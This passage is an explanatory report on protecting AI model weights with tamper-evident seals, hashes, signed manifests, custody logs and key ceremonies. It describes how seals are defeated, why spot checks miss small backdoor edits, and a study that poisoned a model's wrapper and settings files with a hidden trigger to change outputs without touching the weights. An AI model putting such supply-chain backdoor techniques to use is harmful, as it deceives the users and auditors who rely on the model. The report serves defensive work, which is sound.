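- The written records would reveal a seal with a different number.
- No duplicate seals existed.

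None of the conditions held. Better-made seals would have helped with the second, but the others depended mainly on where people put the seals, whether they replaced them, and how they managed the seal numbers.

The state responded by adding tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap to the original plastic strap for the November 2008 election. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, Appel found that anyone could buy such seals for about 50 cents and up. He worked out how to defeat all of them after about a day in his basement. In January 2009 the state told the court that it was replacing those seals with new ones, as Appel recounted on the blog Freedom to Tinker.

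The plaintiffs then called Roger Johnston of the Los Alamos study. His evidence, described in Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say*, focused on the protocol. Inspecting a seal properly can mean removing it or comparing it with magnified photographs taken when it was fitted, which is far more work than the unaided glance that ISO has in mind. Inspecting the seals on 10,000 machines would cost more than $100,000 per election, and the state would also have to train inspectors on four kinds of seal.

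Appel's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (abstract in Schneier, 2011) concludes that New Jersey's protocols were "not at all effective". The case is strong evidence that a bad protocol can make any seal useless, but weaker evidence that a good protocol can make a cheap seal effective, because New Jersey's seals were also easy to defeat.

The trial judge was less worried than Appel about actual attacks, because Appel's team had needed a month with a machine to hack it and the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had done so in the past. In 2013 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, accepted that reasoning in *Assemblyman Reed Gusciora v. Christopher J Christie* but ordered further hearings on testing and training. By then the state had reported holding training sessions for 143 county election staff and introducing a computer system to track every machine and its seals.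 The judge may have been right that an attack would be difficult, but a lack of known tampering is not very reassuring when half the seal numbers are missing.

Even a well-run protocol depends on who inspects the seals. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections*, Appel points out that election officials both keep the machines and check the seals, although voters and losing candidates also need to trust the result. Corrupt officials could hire incompetent inspectors or neglect to train them. A host that stored a developer's drives and inspected their seals would have a similar conflict of interest.

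### What training can fix

Johnston and Warner are more optimistic than their results might suggest. They found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of their attacks, often just a change in how people fit or inspect the seal. For another 27 per cent, the countermeasures were feasible but harder or more expensive. Inspectors need to know the weaknesses of the particular seal, look for the likeliest attacks, and practise on attacked samples. General expertise may be a poor substitute for this, which could help explain the result with the 71 specialists.

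These percentages count attacks, though, so blocking 60 per cent of them does not make 60 per cent of seals secure, because an attacker needs only one attack that still works. Users also have to adopt the countermeasures. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported that users almost never made the simple changes that could have dramatically improved their seals.

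### The Time Trap

Johnston thought conventional seals had a more basic flaw. When somebody opens one, it has to preserve the evidence, such as a broken strap or an entry in electronic memory, until an inspector arrives. In the meantime, the intruder can repair the strap, erase the entry or replace the seal with a counterfeit.

His alternative, the anti-evidence seal, starts with a secret that shows nobody has opened the container, and erases that secret when somebody does. An intruder then has no mark to hide, and a counterfeit seal is useless without the secret.

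The Time Trap, a prototype with about $8 worth of parts, works like this:

1. The user presses a button, and the seal picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535, based on the exact microsecond of the press. The user writes down the key, puts the seal inside the container and closes the door.
2. Every minute, the seal uses the key and the time to compute a two-letter code. The display stays blank.
3. When a sensor detects light, the seal erases the key within microseconds, and parts of the program that computes the codes within milliseconds. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
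4. The inspector opens the container and checks that the displayed time is the current time. Anyone with the key can then calculate whether the code is correct for that time.

Suppose a thief opens the container at 2 a.m. and the inspector opens it at 9 a.m. The thief sees the 2 a.m. code, but the inspector will expect the 9 a.m. code, which the seal can no longer produce because the key is gone. The thief has to guess that code to counterfeit the display.

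Each of the code's two letters comes from a set of 13 that people are unlikely to confuse, so there are 169 possible codes and a blind guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. The thief gets one guess per container. Someone who broke into 100 containers would have about a 45 per cent chance of opening at least one undetected, but would expect to set off about 99 alarms. That would ruin a smuggling business, though it might not deter someone who needed to succeed only once. A third letter would cut the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 2,197.

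These odds assume the thief knows nothing about the key. But there are so few possible keys that someone who understood the program could use the displayed code to narrow them to about 388, and might then have somewhat better odds than 1 in 169. A longer key would remove this advantage.

The Time Trap also exposes inspectors who skip their work. If headquarters keeps the key and asks the inspector to report the time and code, an inspector who never opened the container has to guess them. By contrast, recording an ordinary seal's serial number shows only that somebody read the number.

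Johnston and Warner list several weaknesses. Batteries run down, and a blank display looks like a break-in. The sensors may raise false alarms, or an intruder may find a way past them. Somebody has to keep the key secret, because anyone who obtains it can forge the right code. The seals require more work than most users put in. The "high" security rating for the Time Trap is the inventors' own, and they concede that their prototypes may not be the best version of the idea. They also found very little interest in Washington in better seals.

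### Chips that erase their keys

Security chips use the same principle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes enclosures with a fine electrical conductor running through the walls. Cutting or drilling into a wall changes the conductor's resistance or capacitance, and when the device detects this change, it erases its secret keys. Without those keys, it can no longer sign the reports that prove its identity, so a missing signature reveals the intrusion, much as a missing code does with the Time Trap.

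A chip that responds to tampering by erasing the only available decryption key can protect the contents as well as reveal the tampering, because the encrypted data becomes unreadable. The Time Trap reveals tampering but leaves the cargo unchanged.

Some designs need no battery. The device measures tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure and derives its key from them instead of storing it. Damaging the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key. Because this check may take seconds, Petrie and Aarne suggest pairing it with sensors that can respond within milliseconds.

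They also suggest that AI chips should regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that operators can investigate any chip that stops sending it. Johnston and Warner proposed the same thing for cargo and called it "Town Crier" monitoring. An intruder can block an alarm without the owner noticing, but blocking an expected "all OK" signal alerts the owner, and only an untouched device can produce that signal.

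### Seals on drives and servers

Seals can protect weights directly when a developer ships them on drives. The developer can encrypt the weights, copy them onto the drives, lock the drives in a sealed case and send the decryption key separately. An intact seal is then evidence that nobody opened the case and copied the drives on the way, which neither encryption nor a hash can provide. Copying matters even when the files are encrypted, because a thief could keep a copy and wait for the key to leak.

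That reasoning depends on the case as much as on the seal. If someone can reach a data port without opening the case, the seal is no more useful than the one on New Jersey's vote cartridges. An intact seal also doesn't rule out copying before the drives went into the case or after they came out.

Seals on servers protect weights where the host decrypts and runs them. Physical access is a danger there. Two attacks disclosed in 2025 extracted secrets from secure processors using a device inserted between the server's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that well-guarded data centres are harder targets because such attacks require physical access. A sealed enclosure would be especially useful when the server is in a customer's building, where the customer controls physical access.

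Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show tampering from those that respond to it by erasing keys or disabling the chip. The first, simpler kind probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and could use seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some of the older seals may be breakable, but argue that it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

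This argument works well for their main purpose, verifying agreements about how countries use computing power. A country cheating on a large scale would need many chips, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, which might mean tampering with just a few servers. By the time an inspector noticed a broken seal, the copy would be gone. Marks on the enclosure are therefore much less useful against theft than keys that are erased before the thief can use them.

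Cameras may also be harder to adapt than Petrie and Aarne expected. They point out that data centres typically already have cameras, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found that the tamper-proof kind used by nuclear inspectors is not commercially available.

Whether an enclosure is good enough depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends grading protection by the attacker's resources instead of calling a device "tamper-proof". The best existing devices are small cryptographic processors certified to the highest level of FIPS 140, an American government standard. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. It was unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state.

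*AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains part of the uncertainty by noting that the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. It reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist such attackers is 18 months to four years away. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a small cryptographic processor because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through openings in the enclosure, and an attacker could use any of them to get in.

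Buyers who want tamper protection built into a chip need to ask for it early. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for defending AI systems against states, calls for purchase contracts to specify this protection while the chipmaker is still designing the chip.

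## Hashes and signatures as the seal on a weight file

Weights sent over a network have no case to seal, so the sender hashes the files and signs the hashes, which then serve as the seal. Johnston and Warner's team could defeat half of the physical seals they studied in 43 seconds or less, but nobody can defeat a sound hash like that. The weak points are the signing keys, the checking software, and any files the sender forgot to hash.

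### What a hash guarantees

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 32 bytes. It cuts the file into 64-byte blocks and mixes them in one at a time, with each step starting from the result of the last. A 2 TB file takes about 31 billion steps.

According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), one security property a hash function needs is that nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it. A developer can then publish the hash of secret weights without revealing them. A closely related property protects the recipient, because someone who has the real file cannot feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Finding one by trying files at random would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

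A hash function also needs collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two files with the same hash. This matters when the sender is dishonest. A developer who could make two models with the same hash could give the well-behaved one to an auditor and sell the other, and both would match the auditor's records. The developer has an easier task than an outsider because it can choose both files, but it would still need around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far more than any computer could make.

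A hash doesn't show who computed it. An attacker who replaces the weights can hash the replacement just as easily, so the recipient also needs a signature.

### Making and checking a signed manifest

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it puts one signature over a whole set of files. The process has four steps:

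1. The developer's software hashes every file in the release and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
3. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the weights themselves stay as they were.
4. The recipient's software hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

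Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a small IBM language model. The first check succeeded. The tester then deleted one settings file, and the next check failed, although no weight had changed.

Developers could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that people could then mix files from different releases. Someone could combine new weights with old settings, and every signature would still be valid. Packing everything into one file is awkward for large models. Hugging Face, which hosts models, recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB, so a 2 TB model would have about 100 of them.

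The format lets a company sign with a key certified by its own certificate authority, with a plain key that has no certificate, or through Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services. Sigstore spares developers from guarding a long-lived key. A developer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking a signing key to that identity and records the signature in a public transparency log. Developers who don't want to disclose that they have signed an unreleased model can run a private version of Sigstore.

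The recipient must specify whose signature to expect. Anyone can open an account and sign a model with Sigstore, so software that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's.

Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer launched the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025. People from Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed to the wider effort. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major model hub to offer signatures.

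One of the signed models in that catalogue is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, not that they are the ones Meta released. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal anything done to the files before then. The catalogue's models are also ones that customers download, and a company that signs those may not sign the closed weights it sends to a host.

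### Checking one piece at a time

If a manifest lists only one hash per file, a recipient who wants to check any part of a 20 GB file has to hash all of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the recipient check one part without hashing the rest.

Suppose the developer splits 2 TB of weights into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,000 hashes. Repeating this leaves 500, then 250, then 125, with padding whenever the number is odd. After 11 rounds one hash remains, called the root, and the developer signs only that.

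To check piece 700, the recipient needs the piece itself, the signed root and 11 other hashes, one from each round. The recipient hashes the piece, joins the result to the neighbouring piece's hash, and hashes the pair. The recipient then joins that result to the neighbouring pair's hash, hashes again, and so on. After 11 rounds, the result should match the signed root. The proof is 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes, for a piece of a billion bytes.

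With so few pieces, the recipient could skip the tree and keep all 2,000 hashes, which take up only 64 kB. The tree is more useful when the pieces are small. Gan and Ghodsi use pieces of 8,192 bytes by default, which would divide 2 TB into about 244 million pieces. A complete list of hashes would take up nearly 8 GB, but the proof for one piece would grow only to 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

Both sides have to split the model into pieces in the same way. If they use different piece sizes or a different order, identical weights will give different root hashes.

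### Why spot checks miss small edits

Hash trees let an auditor check only a sample of a file, but a sample can easily miss a small change. If an auditor asks a host for 100 of the 2,000 pieces, chosen at random, and somebody has altered one piece, the chance that the sample includes it is 5 per cent. Hashing everything would reveal the change with near certainty, because the chance of an altered file matching by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

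The sample does better when the attacker changes more:

| Altered pieces out of 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 58 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.998% |

Dividing the file into smaller pieces doesn't help, because an auditor who reads a twentieth of it still has a one-in-twenty chance of reading any particular altered byte. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one altered piece, the auditor would have to check 1,900 pieces, and checking the whole file would take little more work. Repeating the spot check helps slowly. If the auditor read a new random twentieth of the file every day, it would take 14 days to have a better than even chance of finding the altered piece.

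Sampling is a reasonable way to check whether a host has lost part of a model or replaced all of it, but it is a poor defence against a careful backdoor, which may involve very few weights. Someone planting a backdoor needs to succeed only once, whereas a smuggling business must get many loads through, which is partly why customs can tolerate opening only a few per cent of containers.

### Checking cargo that the carrier cannot read

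Neither the courier nor an authority supervising the transfer should be able to read the weights, but both can check them if the developer signs two hashes for each file. The developer hashes the plain file, encrypts it, hashes the encrypted version, and puts both hashes in one signed manifest. The courier needs no decryption key to hash the encrypted files at pick-up and again at delivery. The host also checks the encrypted files, then decrypts them and checks the results against the plain-file hashes.

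These checks help show where something went wrong. If the encrypted files match at pick-up but not at delivery, the damage happened while the courier had them. If they match at delivery but the decrypted files don't match, the courier is not to blame. The developer may have made a mistake preparing the shipment, or the host may have used the wrong key. The TIR Convention needs a rule for assigning an irregularity to a country when nobody knows where it happened, but parties who hashed the files at every handover would rarely need one.

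The hash of an encrypted file can also act as a serial number. Encryption software normally adds fresh random values each time, so two shipments of the same weights have different hashes. If an encrypted copy turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the developer can tell which shipment it came from. This no longer works after decryption, because the decrypted copies are identical.

The courier still has to trust that the contents are what the developer says they are. A developer could encrypt the wrong model, or files that aren't a model at all, and the encrypted files would match the manifest at every stop. Only someone with the key could discover the problem, just as customs officers normally discover a false TIR declaration only when they open the lorry at its destination.

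### Weighing the weights

Hashing can show that model weights have been altered, much as a weighbridge can show that a lorry is heavier than the driver declared without anyone opening it. Unlike a weighbridge, a hash has no margin of error. A smuggler can also replace one cargo with another of equal weight, but nobody can feasibly make a substitute file with the same hash.

Unlike a reading of 18 tonnes, though, a hash is useful only when someone compares it with a reference hash. A mismatch also doesn't show how large the difference is, since one flipped bit and an entirely different model both produce one. A hash tree can show which pieces differ.

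A matching hash can connect weights to earlier work on them. If an auditor tests a model and records its hash, anyone who later finds the same hash knows that the auditor tested those weights. The match itself doesn't reveal anything about what the model does, since a backdoored model can be hashed in the same way as any other.

### The files outside the signature

The same weights can give users different answers if the files used with them differ. Templates turn a user's question into the text the model receives, settings control how it generates an answer, and other code formats the result.

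Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed how an attacker could alter a model's answers without touching the weights. They hid a marker in the wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and formats answers, and put matching hash values in a settings file. When the two files matched, the wrapper changed the answer, for example by adding a banner. Someone inspecting either file alone would have had trouble spotting the attack.

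The researchers tested 15 models and measured how often the alteration was still visible or working in the final output. For the five models in their main results, the rate was 91 to 100 per cent with no defence, and 75 to 82 per cent when signatures covered items such as the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings.

Signing probably contributed little to that drop, since a signature cannot protect a file it doesn't cover. The hidden trigger worked every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100 per cent to how the tests displayed, parsed and filtered the answers.

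If the signature covers the full set of files, changing the wrapper or settings invalidates it. Whether this blocks the attack depends on whose signature the recipient requires. The attacker in the study takes a sound model, adds altered files and uploads the package again, and could also sign the whole package under another name.

The experiment is limited because the alterations were deliberately harmless and the trigger needed a secret key that someone had to supply when the system ran. An outsider who could change only the published files could not have set it off, but an insider at a host might have.

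A developer sending weights to a host should therefore sign every file it ships, and the host should reject any extra files that arrive with them. The developer's signature still cannot cover the code and settings that the host adds itself.

### How long it takes to hash 2 TB

Spoczynski and Melara's estimates of hashing time are hard to reconcile. They estimate that an ordinary processor (CPU) can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. At that speed, 100 GB would take only about a minute and 2 TB would take 12 to 24 minutes.

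Even the slower estimates are tolerable for a single delivery. A 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes to deliver 2 TB, and at the faster speeds a host could hash the pieces as they arrived. Splitting the model into pieces also lets several processors share the work, whereas plain SHA-256 must process a file in order. The delay matters more if a host checks the weights every time it loads them, on every machine.

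Two papers in October 2025 proposed hashing weights on GPUs, because the weights usually end up there. Gan and Ghodsi built and timed such a system. One of their test models, the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Their best method hashed the weights in place in GPU memory, without first copying them into one block, and was between 11 and 269 times faster than the CPU.

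The 269-fold gain was for a different hash function, SHA-3. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the GPU's advantage there was smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times across methods and models. The tests ran on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model is more than 600 times the size of GPT2-XL and would not fit on it, so these results are only a rough guide to the speed at 2 TB.

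Spoczynski and Melara designed their version for Intel GPUs. They give calculations of its speed, whereas Gan and Ghodsi report timings. High-end GPUs can read their own memory at up to 3 TB a second, so in principle they could hash a terabyte in seconds. But the weights have to reach that memory first, and the connection Spoczynski and Melara describe carries 32 GB a second. Moving 2 TB through it would take about a minute, however fast the hashing was.

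Besides being faster, hashing the weights on the GPU that will run them gives an attacker less opportunity to alter them after the check. If a CPU does the checking, an attacker may be able to change the weights on their way to the GPU. However, Spoczynski and Melara list tamper-proof verification as something that will need future hardware.

### What the check relies on

Anyone who obtains the developer's private key can sign altered weights, and the recipient's check will succeed. Attackers may instead trick or hack a certificate authority to get a certificate in the developer's name. Gan and Ghodsi's system copies the private key into GPU memory to sign there, so the developer has to protect that memory too. Theft of the key also casts doubt on older signatures, unless reliable evidence shows that the developer made them before the theft.

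An attacker might not need the signing key. An older model still has a valid signature, even if the developer has since found a serious flaw in it, and the attacker could send that model in place of the new one. The recipient therefore has to check that the signed version is the one it ordered.

The recipient also relies on the checking software, since a corrupted program could report success for any file. NVIDIA recommends comparing the hash of the downloaded program with an expected value, partly to catch impostor packages with similar names. That helps, but the expected value must also come from a trustworthy source. If the host runs the check, the developer has to trust the host to report the result truthfully.

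Finally, the recipient needs an authentic copy of the public key. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate containing the public key from the same NVIDIA service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. A customs officer would have the same problem if the only record of the correct seal number had travelled in the lorry. A developer and a host who work together regularly can avoid this by exchanging public keys once, in person or over a separate channel, and keeping them.

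### The December 2026 disclosures

All of this assumes that the underlying mathematics is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

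The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected what others had learned or inferred by the day before. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from government guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised assuming that RSA, another widely used system, was affected too.

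Elliptic curves matter for model signing because ECDSA, a common signature method, is based on them. Gan and Ghodsi's system uses ECDSA, and they mention that Sigstore can use it too. In guidance issued on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several algorithms, including some widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA did not say any of them had been broken. Two days later, Johnson (2026) reported in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that Google's Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA with P-256.

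A flaw in a signature method need not affect hashes. In ECDSA, the developer calculates the public key from the private key, and the method is secure only while nobody can reverse the calculation. A mathematical shortcut could let an attacker work out the private key and sign altered weights in the developer's name. SHA-256 has no private key, so the attacker would need to find a different file with the same hash, and a shortcut for elliptic curves would not help with that.

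The joint statement gives only indirect evidence that hashes are safe. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. A serious weakness in SHA-256 would therefore have affected a standard that the companies say is unaffected.

If ECDSA did fail, a host that already had the correct hashes from a trusted source could keep using them. Other recipients could no longer be sure who had signed a manifest. The developer could fix this fairly easily by re-signing the manifest with a newer method, without rehashing 2 TB of weights.

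Encryption is harder to repair than signatures. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have the means. If someone recorded an encrypted transfer of weights and the key-exchange method was later broken, the developer could do nothing to protect that copy. This is a good reason to replace key-exchange methods before signatures. American federal deadlines follow the same order, with the most important systems required to replace their key-exchange methods by 2030 and their signatures by 2031.

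Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography, once several years away, up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies supported a faster move, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds all offer Claude. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggests that larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may be adequate as a stopgap.

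It is less clear which new signature method developers should choose for weights they want to protect for years. ML-DSA, one of the main new standards, depends on the difficulty of problems involving lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Otto reported that Anthropic, in separate research published days before the joint statement, found no practical way to break ML-DSA but became "somewhat less confident" in its mathematics over the long run. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that was not in production use.

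SLH-DSA does not use lattices. Its main drawback is that its signatures are about 8 to 50 kB, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA with P-256. The extra size is a nuisance for a website that sends signatures to millions of visitors, but it hardly matters next to 2 TB of weights. A developer could sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and tell recipients to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated methods.

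## Custody logs and signed statements about what was sealed

A valid signature and matching hashes show that a recipient has the files the developer signed, but not who else has held a copy or whether the developer signed the right model. Custody records track who has held copies. Somebody has to sign a statement about how the model was trained or tested to vouch for the model itself.

### One model, two hand-overs

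In this invented example, a developer sends a 2 TB model to a host, and a week later the host passes a copy to an auditor. The hashes below are shortened to four characters.

| | Developer to host | Host to auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by | Developer | Developer |
| Released | 3 March, 09:00 | 10 March, 14:00 |
| Received | 3 March, 09:27 | 11 March, 10:15 |
| Decrypted and matched | 3 March, 09:50 | 11 March, 11:30 |
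| Carried by | Network | Courier, two drives, case seal 40718 |
| Hash of encrypted files | a902 | 3fd8 |
| Hash of plain files | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Hash of previous record | None | e55b |
| Signed by | Developer and host | Host and auditor |

The plain files have the same hash in both columns, which shows that the auditor's copy matches the developer's original. The encrypted files have different hashes because the host encrypted the plain files again for the auditor. The developer authorises both hand-overs because a host could truthfully record a hand-over it had no right to make.

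The developer and the host both sign because, if only the developer signed, it could invent a delivery and the host could deny a real one.

A host could still copy the expected hash from the manifest and sign without checking the files. The developer can prevent this by sending a random number with each shipment and asking the host to hash the number and the plain files together. The manifest doesn't contain this new hash, so the host needs the files to compute it. The developer can check the result by computing the same hash from its own copy.

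When the auditor finishes, it should delete its copy and record the deletion in a signed log entry. The entry can't prove that no copy remains, since nobody can inspect every drive the auditor might own.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who changed the record of 3 March would break its link to the record of 10 March. This gives little protection if the host keeps all the records, because the host could delete the latest one without breaking any link. A transparency log is a shared list of records that people can add to but cannot rewrite without detection.

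The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, like the one for pieces of a model file, and signs the new root whenever it adds entries. An inclusion proof, which works like the proof for one piece of a model, shows that the log contains a particular entry. The proof needs 20 hashes in a log of a million entries.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends one hash, covering entries five to eight. The auditor hashes the saved root together with this value and checks that the result equals the new root. If the operator has altered any of the first four entries, it cannot feasibly find a value that passes this check. Logs of other lengths may need a few more hashes.

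The auditor can run this check only if it saved an earlier root. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the developer and the other to the auditor. Each version would pass its own checks, so the developer and the auditor need to compare the roots they received.

The log can't reveal a transfer that nobody recorded. If one of the host's employees copies the weights to a personal drive without logging it, every proof still succeeds. The proofs also succeed if both parties sign a false record.

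Somebody therefore has to keep comparing the log with records made for other reasons. If the developer has issued three decryption keys but the log shows two hand-overs, an entry is missing. If 2 TB left the host's network on a day with no recorded release, someone should find out why. The same person has to follow up on releases that have no receipt. American customs could not say how many of its shipments were overdue, and making its records tamper-proof would not have corrected them.

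Thieves could also use a public log to learn when and where weights were moving. The parties can avoid this by logging only the hash of each record and showing the record itself to people who need it.

### How the internet guards its root key

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has used similar methods since 2010 to protect a cryptographic key. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a security extension adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Trust in those signatures starts from this key, called the root key-signing key. ICANN keeps it in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, people gather at one of the sites for a ceremony where they use the key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter.

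IANA, the ICANN team in charge, sets the rules. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a signing normally requires at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a technician, one person for each of two safes, and three of the site's seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN. They work through a script:

1. The safe controllers open the safes. Each officer's smart card is in a locked box that opens only with the officer's key and the administrator's key together.
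2. Participants take the module and the cards out of numbered tamper-evident bags, after checking the bags.
3. The company that maintains the root zone has sent a file of keys to sign. Someone the participants know reads out its hash over a loudspeaker phone, or the software checks that the file follows on from the previous request.
4. The module signs the keys, and staff copy the signatures onto portable media.
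5. Participants put the equipment and cards into signed, sealed bags and return them to the safes.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns one of the internal witnesses to check that the administrator follows the script and to record every deviation as an exception. IANA then publishes the evidence. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's audit log, and a certificate showing that two old modules were destroyed.

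Couriers must carry any new key between the sites. They all initial the package and check the bags on arrival, and they should not travel as a group. Nobody may use the key until staff have confirmed that it is in the safe and that the chain of custody is unbroken. A developer could copy this rule by withholding the decryption key until the host has signed for the encrypted files.

In July 2010, Moreau (2010), a Canadian consultant, objected on a cryptography mailing list that only tamper-evident bags had protected the key material on the first such journey, between Virginia and California. Moreau wanted formal rules requiring several trusted couriers to act together. The worry was reasonable, given how easily Johnston and Warner's team defeated seals. The 2022 procedure requires couriers' backup copies to be encrypted, so a thief who defeated a bag would still need another key to decrypt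 them.

### What has gone wrong at the ceremonies

Small deviations are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), a crypto officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception in the officer's two years in the role.

A much larger problem arose on 11 February 2020, when a safe in El Segundo would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the fault the next day. Davies (2020), who runs IANA, reported in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that drilling into the lock took about 20 hours over two days and set off some of its anti-burglary defences. Davies said the ceremony took place four days late.

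Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home, so four of them sent their keys to four different people in Los Angeles. According to IANA, quoted in The Register (2020), the officers had wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. Staff would open each bag only during the ceremony, so that the officer who sent it could check the key's condition. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a plan to have only seven people in the facility and to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. Emergency rules in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now allow officers to send their keys ahead in this way.

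Dan Kaminsky was one of seven people who each held a share of the key that decrypts the backups. When he died in April 2021, neither ICANN nor his family knew where his share was. Davies said at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that it took months to trace it to a bank in New York, where the family had the deposit box drilled open. The share was still in its tamper-evident bag from 2010, and Davies had "full confidence" that nobody had tampered with it.

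That seems generous for an eleven-year-old bag, but the risk was small because one share cannot decrypt anything by itself. Kaminsky had also confirmed every year that the share was safe, though nobody at ICANN had tested it since 2010. IANA's 2022 rules for recovering a share are stricter. Staff should treat a share as compromised if there isn't enough evidence that the chain of custody was unbroken, even if nobody can show that anyone touched it.

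Developers could adopt most of this, although a company that sends new models to dozens of data centres would have to automate what nine people do in an afternoon. The main reason for the seals applies less well to model weights. Davies explained that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because staff who detect a break-in can replace the key. A developer who detects a theft of weights can't make the stolen copy useless. Detection is more useful against alteration, since the developer can send the files again.

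### Vouching for the contents

A custody record can be perfect even if the wrong model was sealed. To check which model was sealed, a recipient has to rely on people who saw the model being trained or tested. They can put what they know in a signed statement that includes the model's hash. Engineers usually call this statement an attestation, which is easy to confuse with remote attestation by a processor.

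The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, divides the claims in such statements into three kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Our release has the hash 7c1e | Hash the files |
| Provenance | This process made model 7c1e from this data | Very difficult |
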